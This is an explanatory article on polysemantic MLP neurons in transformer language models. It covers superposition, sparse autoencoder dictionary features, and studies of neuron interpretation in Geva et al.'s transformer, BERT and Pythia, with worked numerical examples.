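# Polysemantic MLP neurons in transformer language models

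## MLP neurons and what makes one polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron responds to several kinds of input that have no evident connection. Language models contain many of them. For example, one neuron in a small research model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*).

Such neurons complicate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output from its internal parts. No single description fits a neuron with four unrelated meanings, so the obvious way to read a network, describing what each neuron detects one at a time, doesn't work for it. Connections are harder still to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Zoom In* that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

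### From tokens to the MLP block

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

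Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take up something from "river" a few tokens before. Its MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block) then works on each position by itself:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer vector, σ acts on each entry separately, and W_out brings the result back to the original length. The two b terms are constants. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many later models use GeLU, a smoothed version that dips a little below zero.

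The MLP neurons are the entries of the long middle vector, measured after σ. Written out for neuron number i:

a_i = σ(w_in,i · x + b_in,i)

MLP(x) = b_out + Σ_i a_i w_out,i

A neuron has three parts. Its input weights w_in,i are a row of W_in and determine which residual-stream vectors activate it. Its activation a_i is a single number for each token. Its output weights w_out,i are a column of W_out, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. These output weights are the same whatever made the neuron fire. A neuron that fires on both Korean text and citations therefore adds a vector in the same direction in both cases, and only the other active neurons can distinguish them.

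Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its logit weights, which measure how much the neuron, when active, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. These weights capture nearly all of the neuron's effect in a one-layer model, but only its direct effect in a deeper model, where later layers also use the neuron's output.

The Llama models from Meta use a gated variant of the block, called SwiGLU, and leave out the constants. Each neuron there has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

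a_i = SiLU(w_gate,i · x) × (w_up,i · x)

SiLU is another smoothed ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a Llama neuron can have large activations of either sign, and the two signs may occur on different kinds of text.

### Why one might hope for one meaning per neuron

The formula doesn't require any single a_i to mean anything, but σ gives some reason to hope that it does. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows why by removing σ, which leaves two matrices in a row. One could then apply any rotation O to the middle vector and undo it in the next matrix, since W_out Oᵀ O W_in x equals W_out W_in x. The entries of the middle vector would change but the output would not, so there would be no more reason to expect meaning in an entry than in any other direction.

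Rotating a vector before applying σ and rotating it back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes on which σ acts therefore differ from every other direction in the space, and are called a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so by this usage it has no neurons.

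A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. In image networks they quite often do. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves at a particular orientation, and that anything else activates them only rarely or weakly. Results for language models have been poorer. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports blinded experiments in which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what a neuron responds to for only about 35% of the MLP neurons in ordinary transformers.

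### One meaning, many faces, many meanings

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature, and no definition of "feature" satisfies everyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three. The first is any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second is any property that people understand, which excludes properties that a network has learned but people haven't identified. The third is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues use the third definition and acknowledge that it is slightly circular.

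When examining real neurons, we can use "feature" more loosely to mean a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of polysemantic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must also alter the model's behaviour in connection with both. A list of text snippets that activate a neuron can show that it meets the first condition, but not the second.

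A neuron can fire on things that look different without being polysemantic. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied an image classifier whose output neuron for "grocery store" has to recognise rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop from the car park. They sorted the training images of the class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each, and used each average to synthesise an image that would excite the neuron. The synthesised images scarcely resemble one another, and the network classified two of them more confidently as a custard apple and a fig, respectively, than as a grocery store. "Grocery store" still covers them all, so the neuron is multifaceted, which means that it responds to several appearances of one concept.

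InceptionV1 has a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to a shape that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues synthesised images that excite it. The images contained whiskers, eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared shape.

A broad neuron responds to a single wide feature, such as any digit or any text that is not in English, and its list of snippets can look as varied as a polysemantic neuron's. A sensible check is whether the proposed description also predicts where the neuron does not activate. If a supposed "not English" neuron activates on Korean and Russian but never on Arabic, the description is too broad and the neuron responds to some narrower set of things.

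These boundaries are not quite firm, because people judge which features are "seemingly unrelated". Certain neurons in InceptionV1 confused Olah and colleagues at first, until they saw that each one detects fine detail on one side of its field of view and coarse detail on the other, which is a useful sign of an object's edge. Elhage and colleagues grant that a neuron may track a single coherent feature that people don't recognize, but for a neuron that responds to paws and car fronts, they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things. That seems right when each part of the mixture is easy to name on its own, but the argument is weaker for a neuron whose snippets make no sense even in groups.

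### Superposition as an explanation

Superposition is one hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, that is, its own combination of neurons. The features can't each have a neuron to themselves, so some neurons must help represent several.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are almost at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues studied this tradeoff in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features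 were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 registers on each neighbour at about 0.31. This interference would be a serious problem if the features were always active together, but sparse features are rarely active at the same time, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining noise.

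It is less certain whether real language models do the same. The vision model InceptionV1 suggests that real networks can: it has a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Softmax Linear Units* reports an experiment on language models with an activation function, SoLU, that penalises any feature spread over many neurons. SoLU leaves a vector like (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly intact but cuts each entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter. Transformers with this function had more interpretable neurons, but they performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. An added normalisation step restored the performance and kept the share of readily interpretable neurons at about 60%. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the step restores performance partly by letting the spread-out features back in at small size. If spreading features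 were an accident of training, penalising it should have reduced performance only slightly. Elhage and colleagues call the result moderate evidence for superposition, which is fair, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Counting polysemantic neurons can't settle the matter, since at least three other arrangements would produce them.

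One cause of polysemanticity is misalignment between features and neurons. A layer may represent no more features than it has neurons, but along directions that don't match the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds partly to several features. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A neuron may also align with a mixture of features because this lowers the training loss. Bricken and colleagues observed this when they trained transformers in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, even though this constraint rules out superposition.

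Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and text with four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, standard training for language models favours the neuron with two meanings.

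The second arrangement is a nonlinear code. Superposition assumes that each feature has a fixed direction and that distance along it represents the feature's strength. A network could instead use different ranges of the same activation for different things, or make the meaning of one neuron depend on the state of another. Such a neuron would fire on unrelated inputs, and no set of directions would separate them. Barez and colleagues review a fair number of results in which representations were not simple directions, alongside the many in which directions worked well.

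A network could also do some of its work without features. If it has to memorise many arbitrary facts, it could assign each one an arbitrary pattern of active neurons. Each neuron would then be active for a large share of the facts, even though they are unrelated. This is more a theoretical possibility than a finding.

How the features can be recovered depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. If the features are only misaligned with the neurons, some rotation of the layer recovers them exactly. Under superposition, no rotation can do this, and one needs more directions than there are neurons. Neither method helps with a nonlinear code or with pure memorisation.

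### Activation statistics and ablation

Researchers have three main kinds of evidence about what a neuron does. The easiest to gather is activation statistics. They run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the snippets where it is highest, called its top-activating examples. They find most polysemantic neurons this way. But the method can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, or the reverse. The first error can happen when the top twenty snippets all belong to one feature and a second feature produces middling activations. Ferrando and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that different ranges of activation can suggest different interpretations and called the result an "interpretability illusion".

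It is better to sample the full range of a neuron's activations and measure both the specificity of any description (how often the described context is present when the neuron fires) and its sensitivity (how often the neuron fires when that context is present). Even if both are high, the evidence is only correlational, and the model may not use the neuron's activity.

Ablation tests whether the model uses a neuron. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other text, then runs the rest of the model and measures how the predictions change. If a neuron has two suspected roles, such as one in Korean text and one in citations, the experimenter can check whether ablating it worsens predictions on both kinds of text or only one.

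A drop in performance after ablation can come from the intervention itself. If a neuron is rarely at zero, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and later layers may malfunction for that reason alone. Ablation can also make an important neuron seem unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing part, an effect Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair. Ablation alone can show that a neuron matters on some text, but not what in the text it responds to.

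### Dictionary features

The remaining kind of evidence breaks the activity of the whole layer into candidate features and asks which of them a given neuron takes part in. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a few active units out of a much larger set. Each of those units is a dictionary feature. Take the vector a of all the neuron activations on one token. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the reconstruction is

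a ≈ â = b_d + Σ_j f_j(a) d_j

where d_j is the direction of feature j across the neurons, a vector of length 1, and b_d is a constant. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

f_j(a) = ReLU(W_e (a − b_d) + b_e)_j

Training adjusts the directions, the encoder matrix W_e and the constants to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(a)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, weighted by λ, so it favours explanations that use few features. Each direction d_j must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every f_j and lengthening every d_j to match.

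Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with feature directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let b_d be zero. Neuron 1 is part of features 1 and 3, and neuron 2 is part of features 2 and 3, so both are polysemantic. If a token's activations are a = (3, 4), feature 3 alone at strength 5 reconstructs them exactly, and so do feature 1 at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 4 together. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.7 for the pair, so the loss is lower with the single feature.

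An encoder with rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) and constants 0, 0 and −12.5 makes this choice. On (3, 4) the three sums are −1, −2 and 5, so only feature 3 remains after ReLU, at strength 5. The encoder returns only feature 1 on (5, 0) and only feature 2 on (0, 5).

The example also shows where the method can go wrong. If features 1 and 2 were both present, at strengths 3 and 4, the activations would again be (3, 4), and the autoencoder would still return feature 3. The activations are identical in the two cases, so the answer depends on the assumption that features are sparse. The encoder can also miss a weak feature. Feature 3 at strength 2 gives activations of (1.2, 1.6), for which this encoder returns nothing. Finally, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 rather than the true 5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the slight reconstruction error. This is the "shrinkage" that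 Barez and colleagues describe. Several newer designs avoid it, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features on each token.

A neuron's entry in each d_j shows how strongly feature j drives it, which is useful for studying a single neuron. Neuron 1 in the example has an entry of 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 for feature 3, so a short list of named contributions replaces a mixed list of snippets. This list can miss some of what the neuron does, because the dictionary doesn't fully reconstruct the activations. Ferrando and colleagues report a finding by Marks and colleagues (2024) that the unreconstructed part made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and another by Gurnee (2024) that it shifts the model's predictions far more than random noise would. Interpretable dictionary features also don't prove superposition, since, as Barez and colleagues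 point out, these methods can recover such features from a layer without superposition.

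## Several patterns per neuron in an early language model

Before sparse autoencoders were used on language models, researchers studied MLP neurons mainly by reading their top-activating examples. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had annotators do this for 160 neurons, and the annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Whether this average measures polysemanticity depends on what counted as a pattern.

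### Neurons as keys and values

The paper's title refers to an older kind of network component, the key-value memory. It holds a list of vector pairs, each made up of a key k_i and a value v_i. Given an input x, it compares x with every key and returns a mixture of the values, in which the best-matching keys count most:

M(x) = Σ_i p_i v_i, where p_i is proportional to exp(x · k_i)

Leaving out the constants, an MLP block computes Σ_i σ(w_in,i · x) w_out,i, which has nearly the same form as the memory. A neuron's input weights act as a key and its output weights as a value. In the memory, the weights p_i must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one key leaves less for the others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so hundreds can be strongly active at once.

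Every MLP block has this form, even an untrained one, so the resemblance alone is not evidence of what the keys and values mean. Geva and colleagues added the testable conjecture that each key detects a pattern, or a set of patterns, in the text so far, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to come next. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value favours "while". Researchers still use this vocabulary. For instance, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses it to set up an analysis of arithmetic neurons.

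### What the annotators found

The model was a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a corpus of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. It had 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, or 65,536 in all. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer at random and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training corpus. (A prefix is the text up to and including a given token, so "I love dogs" has three: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, they gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to one annotator, a graduate student in natural language processing.

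The annotator looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, described each one, and labelled it shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). A prefix could count towards several patterns. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and 65–80% of the prefixes fitted at least one.

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. In the paper's example from layer 1, the top prefixes for neuron 449 end in the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. Neuron 1935 in the last layer, for example, responds to text about television shows, regardless of the final word. Some neurons combine both kinds of pattern, such as neuron 2546 in layer 6, which responds to military text that ends in "base" or "bases".

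Geva and colleagues also checked this split without annotators. They took 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, deleted the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but this effect was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Some of the difference between first and last tokens is expected, because they measured the activation at the final position, and deleting the last token puts a different token there. The decline from lower to upper layers is more informative, and it agrees with the annotators' labels.

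The values fitted the conjecture only in the upper layers. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token with the highest logit weight to the token that followed the neuron's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance. The early layers may match so rarely because later layers transform their output before it reaches the unembedding.

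For a few neurons, the token they most favoured was very often the actual next token. Neuron 881 in layer 15 most favours "part", which was the next token after 92% of its top 50 prefixes, including one that ends "owing in large". At high activations, this neuron seems to serve a single function, but it is not typical. Even among the 100 neurons whose values most strongly favoured a single token, only 46 had that token follow any of their top 50 prefixes.

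### Do several patterns mean several roles?

The paper includes one complete annotation, for neuron 895 in layer 5. Of the neuron's 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", which the annotator recorded as a shallow pattern. The annotator also recorded a semantic pattern, "press/news related", for four prefixes, three of which also end in "press". The neuron therefore counts as having two patterns, although the shallow one covers all but four of the prefixes. "Press" has several senses in these prefixes, including pushing a button, the news media and a wrestling hold, so the neuron appears to respond to the word rather than to any of its meanings.

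A pattern in this study is a description that fits at least three prefixes. Descriptions can overlap, or one can be a special case of another, and nobody asked the annotators whether a neuron's patterns were related. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could come from neurons with several unrelated roles, neurons with one role that people can describe in several ways, or a mixture of both.

The count may also include patterns that recurred by chance. Geva and colleagues thought a pattern was unlikely to recur in three of 25 random sentences, but they don't report annotating random sentences to check this.

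On the other hand, the count may have missed roles. Two of the three prefixes for neuron 895 that fit neither pattern end in "switched", one short of the threshold, so a longer list might have revealed a third pattern. More importantly, the top 25 out of some 100 million prefixes show only the extreme end of a neuron's activity. Elhage and colleagues used a similar test in *Softmax Linear Units* and later added a caveat that they had become less optimistic that a neuron's strongest activations are a guide to the rest.

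The choice of standard also makes a large difference. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) had one annotator judge 50 MLP neurons from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using the top ten texts for each. The annotator had to classify each neuron as a whole, without knowing whether it was a neuron or a learned feature. Eight neurons responded to a concept, six to something superficial such as a particular word, and 36 to nothing clear. The model and corpus also differ from those of 2020, so the standard can't explain the whole gap. But finding something that three texts out of 25 share is much easier than saying what a neuron responds to.

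The 2020 study gives good evidence that the top-activating examples of MLP neurons contain recognisable regularities, and that these grow more abstract in later layers. It gives only weak evidence for or against polysemanticity. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Geva's group (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes most such neurons as polysemantic, citing work by others that came after the 2020 study.

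### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did include random sentences and repeated their analysis on several corpora. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through its base version and, for each one, kept the final layer's output at a special marker that opens the input. This output is a vector of 768 numbers that often serves as a summary of the sentence.

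Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" for each of the 768 coordinates of the last layer's output, after its MLP block has added its contribution. These are not MLP neurons. Ferrando and colleagues call coordinates like these "units", which is the better word here.

Unit 221's top sentences follow a different pattern in each corpus. Among questions from Quora, they ask about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they begin with a date and report an event. Among sentences from online novels, they describe a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these corpora could have labeled the unit confidently, but the label would have depended on which corpus they chose.

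To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a unit, the top ten along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
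|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activated a unit most strongly clearly had more in common than random sentences did. But the top sentences for random directions had as much in common as those for units, so a convincing pattern did not show that a unit was special. The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

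The bottom row is also relevant to the 2020 study, which used only one annotator per neuron. The percentages imply that a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. That rate doesn't apply exactly to the 2020 study, because the random sets came from other corpora and held ten full sentences rather than 25 prefixes, but chance patterns are evidently not rare.

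Unlike BERT's units, MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so they might have beaten random directions in the test where BERT's units and random directions tied. Ye and colleagues offer some evidence on this from an automated test, in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict where it activates. Neurons in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71, and those in a version with random weights scored 0.68. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was wider, 0.75 against 0.66. Training seems to make MLP neurons easier to describe, but they can score fairly high without it.

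### How a corpus shapes the apparent meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, two of which are properties of BERT's space. Each corpus occupies its own region, distinct enough that a linear classifier can identify which corpus most sentences came from. Sentences close together also tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from one neighbourhood and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme.

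As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose the Quora questions form clusters about songs at (3, 4), physics at (1, 2) and jobs at (−2, 3), while the Wikipedia sentences form clusters about dated events at (2.5, −4) and census figures at (0, −3). If we rank sentences by their first coordinate, songs come top on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia. If we rank them along an arbitrary direction, (−0.6, 0.8), jobs come top on Quora and census figures on Wikipedia. Each ranking puts a single theme at the top in each corpus, though neither direction represents any of the themes.

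The third cause is the annotators. One found 1.6 patterns for each direction examined, and another only 0.56.

Some units did track certain words in every corpus, however. In another test, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each corpus into five bands by a unit's activation, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. In a single corpus, this would happen by chance for 1.7% of the pairs of unit and word. It happened for 23–30% of them within any one corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora at once. The 1.9% is still far above chance, because a trend is much less likely to appear by chance in all four corpora than in one. Most of the trends found in one corpus were absent from at least one of the others.

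A single corpus can therefore hide one of a neuron's meanings or suggest a false one. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and citations would look monosemantic in a corpus without Korean. The top examples can also share a theme that comes from the corpus, as happened with Quora for unit 221. Geva and colleagues had some protection because they searched the model's entire training corpus, so their lists cover the kind of text the model learned from. But a theme common in Wikipedia could still appear on a list for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

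The description of a sparse autoencoder feature can also depend on the corpus its examples come from. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features from their activating examples in each of four corpora. One feature of Apertus-8B, an open model, was described as responding to titles and headings in the Pile (a large mixed corpus), the ends of phrases in web text, passive constructions in Wikipedia, and assembly language in code.

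But a feature's description can change from one corpus to another even when its role stays the same. In the same study, a feature of the small model Pythia-160M appeared to respond to bacteria and infections in most of the corpora and to computer viruses in code. One broad concept of infection could cover both, and the descriptions predicted the feature's activations about equally well in all four corpora.

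Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which can expose a description that holds in only one corpus. The advice also applies to true MLP neurons. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the examples that most activated one neuron changed when researchers switched corpus.

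## Pythia neurons that fire on unrelated phrases

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found this Pythia neuron while looking for neurons that detect compound words such as "prime factors". Many single neurons detected one compound word almost perfectly in the test sets they built, but also fired on a great many other phrases in ordinary text.

Compound words are a good place to look for superposition. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. A single word can also be split into tokens, as when "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard". Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Softmax Linear Units* that neurons in early layers join such tokens into more useful units. There are far more common phrases than neurons in a layer, so a layer that recognises most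 of them can't have a separate neuron for each.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons, so when it succeeds, it also shows which neurons carry the information. When k = 1, it identifies a single neuron.

The researcher first collects tokens that have the property and tokens that lack it, runs the model on them, and records every neuron's activation in one layer. The next step is to choose a set S of k neurons and fit a logistic regression to their activations:

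P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + Σ_{i in S} β_i a_i)))

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, and β_i and c are the fitted weights and constant. The last step is to test the classifier on examples not used to fit it.

Choosing S is the hard part because a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. The fastest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation with the property and without it, then takes the top k. A slower method, adaptive thresholding, fits a probe to many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats this with fewer neurons each time. Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set, but it is so slow that they ran it only on the 50 neurons with the largest average differences and stopped it after a minute.

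They scored the probes by precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over all properties and models in the study, the quick ranking scored an F1 of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, while the slow algorithm scored 0.83 and 0.90. Eight neurons picked at random scored 0.76, so a fair score from several neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

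Precision and recall are more informative when read separately. A neuron with high precision but low recall probably responds to something narrower than the property, such as French nouns rather than French in general. If recall is high but precision is low, the neuron may respond to something broader, or it may be polysemantic. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

These numbers depend heavily on the negative examples. For instance, a probe for politicians' names may find a neuron that responds to any person's name if the negative examples are random tokens, or one that responds to politics in general if they are all names of people who aren't politicians.

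### The 21 compound words

Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. They dropped any pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, then hand-picked those whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. This left 21: blood pressure, cell lines, clinical trials, control group, credit card, federal government, gene expression, high school, human rights, living room, magnetic field, mental health, North America, prime factors, public health, second derivative, side effects, social media, social security, third party and trial court.

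For each compound word, the plan was to collect 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens ending in it, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe used the activations on the last token. For "prime factors", a neuron that detected only "factors" would fail because it would also fire on "risk factors", and a neuron that detected only a preceding "prime" would fail because it would also fire on "prime minister".

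Many individual neurons scored almost perfectly on this test. But the test contained only phrases that shared a word with the target, so it could not measure how a neuron responds to anything else. Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires on 1,950 of the 2,000 "prime factors" snippets and on 50 of the 8,000 others. Its precision and recall are both 97.5%. Now suppose a large corpus contains the same 2,000 cases of "prime factors", and the neuron also fires on 40,000 unrelated phrases there. Its recall on the corpus is still 97.5%, but its precision is below 5%.

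### Neuron 70M.L1.N111

The best-known of these neurons is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the study. (Layers are numbered from 0, so this is the second of six.) Across 300 million tokens of the Pile's test portion, it fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" (probably the beginning of "International Covenant"), and many other phrases with no evident connection to either.

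The neuron's top-activating examples changed when the search covered 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training portion. In 16 of the top 20, it fired on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A reader would probably conclude from this list alone that the neuron detects a German word, and from the probing result alone that it detects a mathematical term.

This resembles the BERT illusion, but it occurs in a true MLP neuron, and both samples came from the same corpus. The second sample was over thirty times larger. A rare phrase that activates the neuron very strongly can be missing from the smaller sample and still fill the top of the list in the larger one. A sample of 300 million tokens wasn't enough to show what this neuron responds to most strongly.

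The evidence for N111 consists of activation statistics. Gurnee and colleagues don't report ablating it on mathematical and German text separately, so it remains untested whether the neuron also meets the causal half of Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of polysemanticity. N111 does not seem to be unusual, however. Gurnee and colleagues also give examples of unrelated phrases that activate neuron 0 of layer 1 in each of the seven Pythia models they studied, and they presumably chose that neuron for its index rather than for what it responds to.

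### Three neurons for "social security"

If each neuron fires on many phrases, later layers can't identify the phrase from one neuron, but they could from several. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that were all active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each neuron also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations was almost always higher on "social security" than on any other combination of tokens in their data.

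The following numbers are invented to show how this can work.

| Last two words | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| olive oil | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| pie chart | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| tax haven | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

No threshold on neuron A alone isolates "social security", because any threshold low enough to include it also includes "olive oil". Neurons B and C have the same problem with "pie chart" and "tax haven". A threshold of 8 on the sum of the three activations isolates "social security", because it is the only phrase that activates all three neurons. If "olive oil" also activated neuron B, at strength 4 for example, its sum would be 10 too and the method would fail.

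Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model, and they give similar plots for all 21 compound words in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. However, they added up the activations themselves and didn't test whether a later layer computes the same sum. A later layer could easily do so, since its input weights can pick out any fixed combination of neurons.

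### Why phrases suit this scheme

In the invented example, "olive oil" and "tax haven" together would produce a sum of 11 and a false detection of "social security". This never happens, because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token, and both phrases are two words long.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model has to distinguish it from the other. This is fairly easy because the feature that is present produces a high total and the other a low one, which a nonlinearity can cut off. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the model has the much harder task of distinguishing this from one feature at double strength. If two independent features each occur on one token in a thousand, exactly one of them is present on about 0.2% of tokens,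 and both are present on only 0.0001%. Rare features therefore seldom cause simultaneous interference, and mutually exclusive features never do.

It also helps that a phrase is either present or absent, because a weak instance of a property that comes in degrees could look the same as interference from something else.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives a rough count of the features that combinations of neurons can represent. If neurons can only be on or off, m of them have 2^m possible patterns. Features that can occur in any combination use up all of these patterns once there are m features. If only one feature is ever present at a time, each can have its own pattern, so ten neurons could represent 1,024 features instead of ten, although reading them out takes a nonlinearity. The "social security" scheme is more restrictive, but if every phrase uses three of a layer's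 8,192 neurons, and no two phrases share more than one neuron, there is still room for about 11 million phrases, with each neuron taking part in roughly 4,000.

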